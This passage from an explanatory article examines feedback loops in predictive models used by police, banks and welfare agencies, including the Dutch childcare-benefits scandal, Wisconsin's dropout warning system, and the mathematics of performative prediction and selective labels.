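If $\lambda_A$ is larger than $\lambda_B$, this is always higher than the current share of red balls, so the share tends to keep rising. Ensign and colleagues show that it eventually approaches 100%, even if the rates are as close as 11% and 10%.

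An agency that only wants to find as many errors as possible might be happy to send every check to the district with the higher error rate. But its data would then imply that almost all errors happen there, and that district's claimants would undergo almost all the investigations. Ensign and colleagues instead set the goal of patrolling each district in proportion to its crime.

Their correction is to discard some of the findings. If the police send the officer to A on 90% of days, they keep a crime found in A with a probability of only 10%, and one found in B with a probability of 90%. The two effects cancel, because $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.1 \times 0.9$, so the balls they add reflect the true rates. In the benefit example, the agency would keep 40% of East's 60 findings and 60% of West's 40, which leaves 24 in each. (Survey statisticians get the same result without discarding data by giving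 each finding a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection.)

The correction works only if the chance of selection is known, and it can't recover information about a district that nobody visits. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to PredPol's inputs in a simulation, the predictions centred on the right split between two Oakland districts but remained noisy.

Crimes that residents report also dampen the loop, because the reports come in regardless of where officers patrol. In one of the Oakland comparisons, the busier district should get 56.7% of the patrols. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives a long-run share of about 60%, compared with 100% from discoveries alone. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

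### Newer simulations

Results from real data are less clear-cut than those from the urn model. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) ran PredPol on Baltimore's crime records for 300 simulated days and compared it with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many recorded crimes. PredPol was the most accurate method in 87.5% of the scenarios and on average spread officers more fairly across neighbourhoods. However, its spread became less fair over time in every scenario, while that of a hot-spot map using a long crime history did so in 37.5% of them.

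PredPol's feedback loop tended to shift officers towards Black neighbourhoods when the simulation used only aggravated assaults, but mostly towards White ones when it used all recorded crimes. This drift sometimes paused or reversed when the pattern of new crime reports changed. The older method had similar problems, so an agency can't avoid feedback just by returning to a simpler rule.

Police patrols at least show whether officers find anything. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) studied a harsher feedback loop, in which the model's prediction of fraud becomes the training label. They used more than 500,000 online applications to open a bank account, about 1% of them fraudulent. A bank that blocks an application never learns whether it was honest, but commonly labels it as fraud when training the next model.

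Because fraud is rare, false fraud labels soon outnumber true ones, as they did in California's unemployment claims. If 1% of applicants commit fraud and the model wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, about 83% of the "fraud" examples used to train the next model are honest people, even if every real fraud is eventually detected.

Pombal and colleagues repeated the cycle over four rounds, moving forward a month each time. In each round they set the threshold so that the model appeared to flag 5% of honest applicants. But after the first round, the validation data they used to set it contained the same kind of false labels, so flagging an honest person whom an earlier model had flagged counted as correct. Measured against the true labels, the false-alarm rate for older applicants rose from about 8% to 30%. The gap between older and younger applicants widened even with separate thresholds for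 each group. Discarding old data seemed to bring the apparent error rate closer to the real one, but it made the gap between the groups larger.

A benefit agency normally checks a case before recording fraud, so its feedback loop should be weaker than the bank's. The exception is an agency that treats suspicion or a claimant's failure to reply as proof, as Michigan's unemployment system did. If Michigan had trained a model on those fraud findings, its loop would have been nearly as strong as the bank's.

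### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

Simulations show what can happen, but the Dutch government is one of the few that have revealed enough about their training data to establish whether it did. Between April 2013 and November 2019, its benefits office, Toeslagen, used a model to assess claims for childcare and rent benefits. Each month the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones from 0 to 1. Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring ones as they had time for.

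*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter sent to parliament in November, describes the training data. The first examples came mostly from claims that staff had already checked by hand. While the model was in use, Toeslagen added the claims that the model had selected and staff had then judged correct or incorrect. The ministry has therefore confirmed that the feedback loop existed. A Deloitte consultant testified to the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of parliament, that part of his team's job was to help make the existing risk model self-learning.

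A second *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), from December, describes two other sources of training examples. When Toeslagen built the model, it used some cases from the forerunner of a register of fraud signals. It also used the outcomes of checks on people on a watch list, whose every application or change went to a caseworker. Ministerie van Financiën's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* reports that, of the roughly 80,000 people whom the model selected for a check from 2014 to 2019, about 700 (less than 1%) went onto the watch list afterward. Each later application or change they made could then become another training example. The figures don't show whether the check was the reason for the listing.

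The quality of the labels was probably a bigger problem. Until October 2019, staff could treat an entire childcare claim as unjustified because a parent hadn't paid a small part of her own contribution. In the 26,054 childcare checks that the model prompted, Toeslagen sent 18,306 letters asking for evidence and received no evidence in response to 7,946 of them (43%). It stopped the benefit in 39% of the 26,054 checks. About a quarter of the checks concerned parents whom the government has since recognised, at least provisionally, as victims of the childcare-benefits scandal. The ministry's documents don't list the label that each case received in training, but if the "incorrect" label followed the caseworker's decision, many of these labels were wrong.

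The model selected unusual claimants. Ministerie van Financiën's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* compares the people selected for a childcare check with all recipients:

| | Selected for a check | All childcare recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly income of applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Has no Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |

The ministry attributes part of this to demography, since people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and can therefore run up the largest debts, but concedes that it can't rule out bias. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls the system a "discriminatory loop". The system treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor from the start.

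The history of that risk factor doesn't fit a runaway loop, however. According to the ministry, its influence shrank over the years because the training data contained more and more correct claims by people without Dutch nationality. Toeslagen dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. This is what recorded clearances should do. When staff checked non-Dutch applicants and found nothing wrong, the next version of the model had evidence against the suspicion. (The ministry thinks that better explanations in other languages may also have reduced mistakes.)

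The model could also single out immigrants through variables other than nationality. One was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which Toeslagen used to estimate how long someone had been in the country. Half of the people selected for a childcare check had held their number for two years or less, while the median for all recipients was 28 years. These figures combine 2015 to 2019, so they can't be used to tell whether this variable became more important as nationality became less important. The Dutch data-protection authority ruled that using nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, regardless of its weight in the model.

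No one knows how much the loop amplified the original bias. Toeslagen also trained the model on some randomly selected claims, which should have dampened the loop, but the ministry didn't state how many in its letters. Measuring the amplification would require retraining the model without the claims its earlier versions had selected, then comparing the new scores with the original ones.

The scores also reached other parts of the government. Toeslagen added them to the assessments of a team that screened signals of abuse, and used them to help choose addresses for joint inspections. It kept using the last scores, from late 2019, for the inspections until July 2020. Findings from the screening and inspections could have entered later training data if the model had stayed in use, but there is no evidence that they did.

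### Student grants and visas

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student grant agency DUO used a score to look for students who pretended to have moved out of their parents' home to get a larger grant. DUO is often mentioned alongside the childcare scandal, but its system worked differently. According to Amnesty International's November 2024 research briefing *Profiled Without Protection*, DUO assigned points based on a student's age and distance from the parents' address, then multiplied them by 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university.

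People chose these weights from experience and "common sense", and DUO never evaluated the system. DUO trained no model on the results of its home visits, so there was no automatic feedback loop. The only documented way past findings could affect later visits was through caseworkers, who chose whom to visit using the score and other criteria, including "possible recidivism". A student with an earlier finding against her was therefore more likely to get another visit, and a wrong finding could lead to a second wrong finding. Nobody has published how often this happened.

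External research found that the system disproportionately selected students with a non-European migration background. It did so for 11 years without being adjusted for the results of its checks. In this respect a fixed rule can be worse than a feedback loop that records clearances, because the weight for vocational education would have stayed the same however many students were cleared. Random selection replaced the score in June 2023, and in November 2024 the government announced that it would reverse the decisions that resulted from the system. The education minister has also planned a new risk-based system. If DUO trained one on the roughly 24,000 home visits it made between 2012 and 2022, it would create the feedback loop that the old system lacked.

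From 2015, the UK Home Office used a tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly according to the applicant's nationality. The charity Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the campaign group Foxglove challenged it in court. They argued that it created a loop in which a nationality's poor record led to a worse rating, the rating led to closer scrutiny and more refusals, and the refusals made the record worse. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a full hearing, without accepting the allegations.

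The role of nationality is undisputed, but the claim that the tool's own ratings affected later risk data is inferred from its design. That inference is reasonable if refusals counted against a nationality. However, the case ended before a court could examine the data, and no public measurement exists of how many refusals the ratings caused. The withdrawal doesn't prove that the feedback loop existed, because the government may have had other reasons to avoid a hearing.

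### Households that drop out of the data

In benefit targeting, the same cycle can leave need unrecorded. If a fraud model wrongly flags a claimant, an investigator may review her file and clear her. But a household that never gets onto a poverty registry has no file, so no later check can show that it was poor. Baumann describes a similar process, the sampling feedback loop, in which a group can disappear from the pool of candidates. His examples include products that work worse for non-native speakers, who then stop using them and stop providing data.

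Budgets can strengthen this loop. Suppose 10,000 households in a region are poor and a programme pays 6,000 of them. Every year, 5% of the recipients lose their place because of a missed letter or a failed identity check. The finance ministry sets the next budget at the number of households actually paid, so there is no money to enrol replacements. After ten years the programme pays about 3,600 households. Its exclusion error has risen from 40% to 64%, but the number of registered poor has fallen by 40%, which an official could report as a decline in poverty. If a model then used the registry to allocate enrolment staff, it would assign fewer to the places where the most people had dropped out.

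A temporary barrier can have the same effect as a steady loss. If an office closes for a year and payments fall, the next budget will be too small to cover everyone who comes back when the office reopens.

Parts of this feedback loop have occurred in South Africa. When approvals for the Social Relief of Distress grant fell in 2022, the Treasury cut the budget to match. The High Court blamed the underspending on barriers in the rules, which is good evidence that exclusion reduced the budget. The evidence that the smaller budget then excluded more people is weaker, because the online application and the bank checks also kept people out.

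In Jharkhand, households received less food once the state based each shop's deliveries on recorded purchases. A family's failed fingerprint check could reduce the shop's next delivery, but the study didn't isolate how much of the households' loss came from failed checks in earlier months.

Neither case involved a predictive model retrained over several rounds, but both show that governments treat low recorded take-up as low need. Sometimes that is right, for example when people have found work and no longer apply. An agency can't tell from its own registry whether people don't need a benefit or need it and aren't getting it, because both lower recorded take-up.

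### Reviewers who know the score

Governments often answer these worries by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. DUO's caseworkers decided whether a student had abused the grant, and Toeslagen's decided whether a claim was correct. Human review can prevent some wrong decisions, but reviewers see only the cases that the score or its users selected, so if all the checks are in East, even perfect reviewers will find no errors in West.

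The problem gets worse when reviewers know a claim's score, because the score can affect how carefully they check. In the two-district example, suppose claims from East come with a high score. Reviewers go through them carefully and catch 90% of the errors, but they skim the claims from West and catch 60%. The 600 checks in East then produce 54 findings and the 400 in West produce 24, so East's share of the findings rises from 60% to 69%.

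Recording clearances no longer solves the problem, because the findings per check are now 9% in East and 6% in West. An analyst who makes no mistakes will conclude that East has a 50% higher error rate, and the next model will give reviewers a new reason to look harder there. A high score might also make a reviewer more willing to read ambiguous evidence as a breach. This could happen at DUO because the law required the agency to show only that a student plausibly didn't live at the registered address.

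Hiding the score from reviewers deals with this second problem. Britain's DWP does this in some fraud checks, and Toeslagen did it too. Toeslagen's reviewers knew neither a claim's score nor why they had received it, and a later comparison found no sign that they treated claims selected by the model more harshly than others. But they applied overly strict rules to everyone, and the model determined who faced those rules most often. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls human review an insufficient safeguard against discrimination and recommends that states ban risk profiling in social security. The Dutch evidence supports the first point. The case for a ban also depends on how people would be selected instead, since caseworkers' hunches create feedback loops too.

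### Outside data and chance

An agency can uncover what a feedback loop has hidden by using data that its own decisions didn't produce. A household survey can find poor families in a district where the registry has none, much as residents' reports bring the police urn model closer to the true crime rates. But outside data have gaps too. Semsar and colleagues describe work by Akpinar and colleagues, who simulated crime in Bogotá using only reports from victims. The models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, regardless of how much crime there was. Tip-offs about benefit fraud could be skewed in the same way if people in some neighbourhoods are quicker to report each other.

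An agency can also make its selection partly random. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, tested this in a simulation of insurance claims. Each claim had two features between 0 and 1, and both had a true weight of 1 in the risk of fraud. The insurer initially believed the weights were 2 and 1. When it always investigated the claim with the highest score, it picked claims with both features at 1 every time. The insurer could learn the sum of the weights from these claims but not each weight separately, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would fit the results as well as the true ones. After 1,000 investigations, the estimates were still wrong.

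In the alternative, the insurer chose claims to investigate by lottery, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted risk. It still investigated suspicious claims more often, but it also checked some it expected to be honest, and its estimates settled at the true weights. Revelas and colleagues haven't proved that the lottery always works, and they didn't test it on real claims. It is easier to show that the usual strategy can fail. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on cases with known outcomes can give a model as far as possible from the right one, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response.

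A few random checks can keep a district in the data, but they don't measure its error rate precisely. Suppose the agency uses the score to send 900 of its 1,000 annual checks to East and spreads the other 100 at random over both districts. About 50 of the random checks will fall in West and find around five errors. An analyst who counts only errors would still see 95 in East and five in West, so the agency also has to record the checks that found no error and mark which checks were random. Even then, the estimated error rate for West would be 10%, plus or minus about eight percentage points. It would take five years of such checks to bring the margin below four points.

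## Performative prediction and the mathematics of retraining

The police urn and the Dutch childcare-benefits model both influenced the data that later went into them. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues proposed a general theory of such models, which they called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), traces the name to the philosophy of language. Someone who says "I promise" is making a promise, not describing one. Similarly, a prediction can change what it predicts, as when a route planner sends so many drivers down a quiet road that it jams.

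In a benefit office the outcome is a recorded label, so a prediction can change what officials write down without changing what claimants do. The mathematics treats both kinds of change the same way, which greatly affects how useful its guarantees are.

### Stable models and optimal models

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let $z$ be a row of data, with features $x$ and a label $y$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the penalty, or loss, for the model's prediction on that row. The risk of a model is its average loss on data from a distribution $D$:

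$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Ordinary machine learning treats $D$ as fixed. Performative prediction replaces it with a distribution map, $D(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of the data after an agency has deployed the model $\theta$. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, describes this map as the theory's key device. The performative risk is the loss a model suffers on the data that it produces itself:

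$$PR(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)).$$

An agency that refits its model to the latest records every year is following a procedure called repeated risk minimisation:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_t)).$$

If the procedure reaches a model $\theta_S$ that is the best fit to its own data, retraining will return the same model again. Such a model is performatively stable. A performatively optimal model, $\theta_O$, has the lowest performative risk of all:

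$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_S)), \qquad \theta_O = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)).$$

An analyst can test whether a model is stable by deploying it, collecting the new records, refitting on them, and checking whether anything changes. Finding the optimal model is usually much harder because the records change with the model, so she has to know what records every other model would have produced.

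### Caseworkers who see the prediction

Suppose an office has overpaid exactly 10% of its claimants. Its model is as simple as possible and gives a single number, $\theta$, the predicted share of claimants with an overpayment. Caseworkers see this number before they open the files. They catch every real overpayment, but the higher the number, the more readily they read an ambiguous payslip as a breach. The recorded rate is therefore

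$$r(\theta) = 0.10 + 0.5\,\theta.$$

An analyst trains the first model on records that predate it, and the model correctly predicts 10%. Caseworkers then record overpayments in $0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 15\%$ of cases. With squared loss, the best prediction for a group is its average label, so the next model predicts 15%. This raises the recorded rate to 17.5%. Another round of retraining raises it to 18.75%, and with further rounds it approaches 20%, where the prediction and the recorded rate are equal.

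The 20% model would pass any test on held-back records, because the predictions caused half of the overpayment findings in those records. Out of 1,000 claimants, 200 now have an overpayment on file, and 100 of those owe nothing.

The optimal model is different again. A label $Y$ is either 0 or 1, so $Y^2 = Y$, and the performative risk is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(Y-\theta)^2] = r - 2r\theta + \theta^2 = (0.10 + 0.5\theta) - (0.20\theta + \theta^2) + \theta^2 = 0.10 + 0.30\,\theta.$$

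This is lowest at $\theta = 0$.

| Predicted rate | Recorded rate it produces | Performative risk | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 | Optimal |
| 10% | 15% | 0.13 | True rate |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 | Stable |

A prediction of zero is optimal even though 10% of claimants have an overpayment, because it makes the labels easier to predict. Squared loss is the sum of the variance of the labels, $r(1-r)$, and the squared gap between their average and the prediction, $(r-\theta)^2$. A prediction of zero is off by ten percentage points, which adds only 0.01 to the loss, and it lowers the variance because caseworkers stop making false findings. The records are then correct, although the model's prediction is too low. A prediction of 20% would match the records, but they would include false findings.

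### The convergence theorem

The predictions converged in this example because each round of retraining halved the distance to 20%. The theorem of 2020 gives general conditions for this. If they hold, then

$$\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta_S\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta_t - \theta_S\|,$$

so retraining converges to a single stable model whenever $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1. The three constants measure different things:

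- $\varepsilon$, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two datasets is the least average change to their rows that would turn one into the other.
- $\beta$ limits how much a change in a row of data can alter the slope of the loss, and so how strongly new data pull on the parameters.
- $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. If the curve is steep, the data pin the parameters down and a small pull won't move them far.

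In the overpayment example, raising the prediction by ten points changes five labels in every hundred, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The slope of the squared loss is $2(\theta - y)$, so $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2. The contraction factor is therefore 0.5, which matches the halving in the example.

Analysts can increase $\gamma$ through regularisation, which adds a penalty to keep the parameters small. If the analyst adds $\theta^2$ to the loss, $\gamma$ doubles to 4 and the factor falls to 0.25. Retraining then settles faster, but at a prediction of 6.7%, with 13.3% of claimants recorded as overpaid. Where it settles therefore depends partly on a technical choice unrelated to overpayments.

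The theorem gives no guarantee if caseworkers react more strongly. Suppose the recorded rate is $0.10 + 1.2\,\theta$, up to a maximum of 100%. Starting from 10%, the predictions go to 22%, 36%, 54%, 74% and 99%, and then every claimant has an overpayment on file. A model that predicts 100% is then always right about the records. Its performative risk is zero, so it is both stable and optimal, although nine in ten of the findings are false. Neither stability nor optimality depends on the intended target, so an agency can't use either to certify that its model is correct.

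### Predictions that come true and predictions that prevent themselves

The overpayment model is self-fulfilling, because a higher prediction leads to more of the predicted outcome. Other predictions are self-defeating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If it predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps her at home.

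Retraining behaves differently when acting on a prediction makes the predicted outcome less likely. Suppose 30% of a school's pupils would drop out without help, and a higher predicted dropout rate $\theta$ brings more help, so that the actual rate is $0.30 - 0.5\,\theta$. If the first model predicts 30%, the next three predict 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, alternating below and above 20% as they converge to it. If help were more effective, with a slope of $-1.2$, the swings would never end. A prediction of 30% would bring enough help to prevent all dropout, so the next model would predict none, the help would be withdrawn, and 30% would drop out again.

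A useful self-defeating prediction looks wrong afterwards. An evaluator who sees a forecast of 30% and an outcome of 15% might conclude that the model is badly calibrated, even though the school used the forecast as intended. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, describe this as a tension between forecasting outcomes accurately and steering them towards good results. A loss such as $(\hat y - y)^2$ measures forecasting. If $y=1$ means that a pupil graduates, the loss $1-y$ measures steering and ignores accuracy.

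Sometimes no single prediction can be accurate. Suppose a pupil has a 30% risk of dropping out without help and 20% with it, and the school helps everyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. Any prediction above 25% triggers help and lowers her risk to 20%, while any other prediction leaves it at 30%. The model can avoid this problem by giving two predictions, one for each decision. Kim and Perdomo write this as a function $p^*(x,\hat y)$, the chance of the outcome for someone with features $x$ who receives the prediction or decision $\hat y$.

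(In this example retraining would alternate between 30% and 20% for ever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms reaches stability whatever the distribution map. The requirement is that their average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. For this pupil, such an algorithm could hover around 25%, sometimes triggering help and sometimes not, so that its predictions are right on average. The guarantee still concerns agreement with the data that the algorithm produces.)

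Kim and Perdomo study a setting they call outcome performativity, in which a prediction can affect the outcome of the person it concerns, but not her features, other people's outcomes or who is in the population. Under this restriction, they prove that one model can provide a near-optimal decision rule for each of many objectives, even conflicting ones, so an agency could change its aim without retraining. Learning the model requires data in which decisions were made at random. Ordinary records rarely meet this condition. Schools, for example, give help to the pupils they worry about.

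The restriction rules out strategic classification. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that it also leaves out shared budgets, where a school that helps one pupil may have less time for another. Benefit decisions often affect other people too. A finding against one carer, for example, can deter others from claiming and so change who appears in next year's data.

### Dropout predictions in Wisconsin

The best evidence on self-defeating predictions in public administration comes from Wisconsin schools. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 features to estimate each younger pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled about 11% of pupils high risk and 6% moderate risk, and recommended that schools attend to the high-risk pupils first.

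*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 pupils across four cohorts. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. These rates show that the system could rank pupils by risk, and that whatever the schools did for high-risk pupils did not come close to closing the gap. If the help had worked perfectly, the three groups would have graduated at similar rates, and the labels would have appeared not to predict graduation.

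To measure the effect of the label itself, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just below and just above the cutoff between categories. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each pupil's estimated chance of graduating and gave a high-risk label if the result was below 0.785. Pupils close to the cutoff on either side are nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates there is probably an effect of the label.

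Changing the label from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6 points. The estimate for a change from low to moderate risk was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Both estimates are positive, but both intervals include zero. Although the dataset was large, only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the high-risk cutoff to be included in that comparison.

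The scores were also consistently too pessimistic, and more so for White pupils. In groups where 80% of pupils went on to graduate, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.6. If schools helped low-scoring pupils to graduate, the predictions would have been self-defeating, but this could explain the 45-point gap for White pupils only if the help was far more effective for those well below the cutoff. The study found an effect of about five points and couldn't measure the effect that far below. A school that went strictly by the scores would also have helped White pupils before non-White pupils with the same actual risk.

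The department trained new models every year, so the effects of earlier scores could in principle have entered the training data for later models. The 2020–21 model for eighth-graders was trained on pupils who had been in that grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16, and at least the last three of those five cohorts had received scores. If the high-risk label helped some of them to graduate, the new model would have underestimated the risk that similar pupils faced without help, and might not have labeled them high-risk.

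An analyst couldn't correct for this with the state's data because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the department never systematically recorded which pupils received help or what kind. The feedback loop was also very slow. A label from 2015–16 first entered the eighth-grade model five years later, so the system had time for about two rounds in its 11 years.

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained a model only on features of the school and its surroundings, such as its size and average test results. Of the 11% of pupils this model rated lowest, 68% graduated, compared with 61% of those rated lowest by a model that also used individual features. Both groups had plenty of room for improvement, so help that raised every pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points would have produced about the same number of extra graduates in either.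 But struggling pupils in good schools would have been less likely to get help under the school-based model. The researchers warn that the result depends on how segregated the state's school districts are and may not hold in places like New York City.

### Retraining when refused applicants have no outcome

The 2020 theorem assumes that the agency sees everyone's outcome, which isn't true when labels are selective. Valdrighi and colleagues studied repeated retraining with selective labels, using a lender that never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

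Their counterexample has two kinds of loan applicant, with $x=-1$ for 90% of them and $x=1$ for the rest. Everyone would repay. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, between 0 and some maximum $B$. The logistic function converts the score $\theta x$ into a predicted probability of repayment, and the lender accepts anyone with a score of at least zero. Raising $\theta$ increases the predicted probability for the small group and lowers it for the large one. With complete data, the best choice is $\theta = 0$, which gives everyone a predicted probability of 50%.

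Suppose the lender starts with any $\theta$ above zero. It accepts only the small group, sees that all of them repay, and raises $\theta$ to its upper limit, $B$. If $B$ is 5, the retrained model gives the accepted group a 99.3% chance of repaying and the refused group 0.7%, although both always repay. This $\theta$ is as far as possible from the value that complete data would produce.

The example is artificial. A model with a second parameter for the overall repayment rate could predict repayment for everyone, and even the "right" answer of 50% is poor. But the example proves that the 2020 guarantee doesn't extend to retraining on accepted cases alone.

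Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to keep the refused applicants in the training data and assume something close to the worst about their missing labels. Suppose the chance of repayment for an applicant with features $x$ lies somewhere between $l$ and $u$. Her expected loss depends linearly on that chance, so the highest possible value is at one end of the range. To get a smooth curve, they use a slightly higher figure,

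$$\bar\ell = \ell_0 + \log\left(e^{\,l\,(\ell_1-\ell_0)} + e^{\,u\,(\ell_1-\ell_0)}\right),$$

where $\ell_1$ is the loss if she would repay and $\ell_0$ the loss if she wouldn't. Accepted applicants keep their ordinary loss, because the lender knows what they did.

Let $\kappa$ be the largest gap that one round of this procedure can open up compared with retraining on complete data, and let $\eta = \varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ be the contraction factor. If $\eta$ is below 1, the long-run distance from the true stable model is at most

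$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\eta}.$$

With a factor of 0.5, the errors can build up to twice the gap from a single round, and with a factor of 0.9, they can reach ten times that gap. The single-round gap shrinks when the lender refuses fewer people or knows more about those it refuses. The result shows that the models stay within this distance, but not that they ever stop changing.

The range for a refused applicant's chance of repayment comes from accepted applicants with similar features. If the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference in the features, and accepted applicants one unit away repay 20% of the time, the refused applicant's chance is between 5% and 35%. But a lender with a strict cutoff can't estimate the 15-point limit from accepted applicants alone.

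Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated lending market based on real credit scores. In each of 400 rounds, the lender saw 100,000 applicants and accepted those whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 50%. Credit scores then rose for people likely to repay and fell for the others, by an amount that depended on the model's prediction. The lender also incurred a penalty for treating Black and White applicants unequally.

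The robust method ended closest to the stable model that full information would have produced, at a distance of 0.212, and its loss nearly matched that of a lender with full information. Training on accepted applicants alone did worse, and pooling data from earlier rounds gave almost identical results to training on accepted applicants alone. This is discouraging for agencies that hope to fix selective labels by keeping more years of records.

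The robust method wasn't very sensitive to mistakes about the constant. The distance grew to 0.282 when the researchers set the constant 50% too high and fell to 0.159 when they set it 50% too low. It fell because the ranges were narrower and still seemed to contain the truth for most people, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will when the constant is too low. The researchers had also chosen the true constant themselves.

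This approach would make people look risky to a benefit office when evidence about them was missing, and the office might check them as a result. If the office knew only that between 2% and 20% of some unchecked group had an overpayment, a flexible model trained with the formula would predict about 12.6%, even if the true rate were 2%. If it knew nothing, the range would be 0 to 100% and the prediction 50%. The method also treats every observed label as correct, so in the overpayment example it would use the false findings both as labels and as evidence about the people nobody had checked.

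### How much a changed sample can teach

Agencies often try a model in a few offices before using it everywhere. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask what an agency can learn from such a pilot if the model changes the behavior of the people it learns from. In the worst case, the pilot group's response confirms the predictions, while the wider population does the opposite. For example, caseworkers in an enthusiastic pilot office might find an overpayment wherever the model predicts one, while claimants elsewhere hear about the model and start sending in complete paperwork.

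Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how much worse a model can do on new people than on its training sample. One part of the limit comes from ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. The other part depends on $m/n$, the share of the sample whose data change after the predictions, and a larger sample doesn't remove it if that share stays the same. An agency's records therefore become less useful for learning about everybody else as its predictions change the lives of more of the people in them.

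To illustrate the limits, the researchers used a 2% sample of German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had a change in at least one feature within 14 days. For a model that predicts who will stay unemployed, the limit on the extra error on new people, compared with the training data, was about 0.3, of which 0.29 was due to the changes and 0.01 to sampling. The error is measured in logarithmic loss, and a model that gives everyone a 50% chance scores 0.69. A model that scored 0.4 on its training data could therefore do as badly as that on new people without exceeding the limit.

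That guarantee is weak, but this doesn't mean the model will fail. The records also don't show which of the 1,816 people changed because of a forecast. Applying the theory properly would require past predictions, which agencies usually don't have. Rodemann and colleagues stress that they meant only to illustrate the theory.

A second illustration used 41,585 job seekers to simulate a policy of sending those with the highest predicted risk to job training. The share who received training ranged from 1% to 50%, and the simulation assumed, for simplicity, that all of them found work. The guarantee became looser as more people were trained. An agency should therefore expect its model's accuracy to become less certain as the programme grows, though few would call this a reason to help fewer job seekers.

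The paper recommends keeping the first model, which was fitted before anyone had reacted to its predictions, and using later data to estimate how strongly people respond. This model has the best worst-case guarantee because nothing had yet distorted its sample, but it isn't always the best model. If the Dutch benefits office had kept its first childcare model, it would have kept the heavier weight on nationality that retraining later reduced.

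### The assumptions in a welfare office

The theory assumes that the data settle fully after each deployment, before the agency retrains. In practice, people and offices take time to adapt. Suppose the caseworkers in the overpayment example make only half the adjustment each year. The predictions then rise from 10% to 12.5%, 14.4%, 15.8%, 16.8% and 17.6%, and continue toward 20%. An analyst would see them rise five years in a row and might well conclude that fraud was growing.

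Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the theory to such cases by letting the new data depend on the previous data as well as the model. They give conditions under which retraining still converges. Their version also allows groups to adapt at different speeds, as claimants with and without a good adviser might. But if an agency has to learn from real deployments and people take years to adjust, finding a good model may still take impractically long, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution.

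Labels can also change long after the agency has trained on them. In 2026 DWP was reviewing Carer's Allowance decisions that went back to 2015, so a model retrained every year would have gone through about ten versions before the corrections arrived.

The law also changes, but the distribution map depends only on the model, so it cannot represent such changes. If a new rule halved the true overpayment rate in the example to 5%, the recorded rate would become $0.05 + 0.5\,\theta$ and the stable prediction would fall from 20% to 10%. The prediction would still be twice the true rate, but an official might take the drop as proof that the model had adapted correctly.

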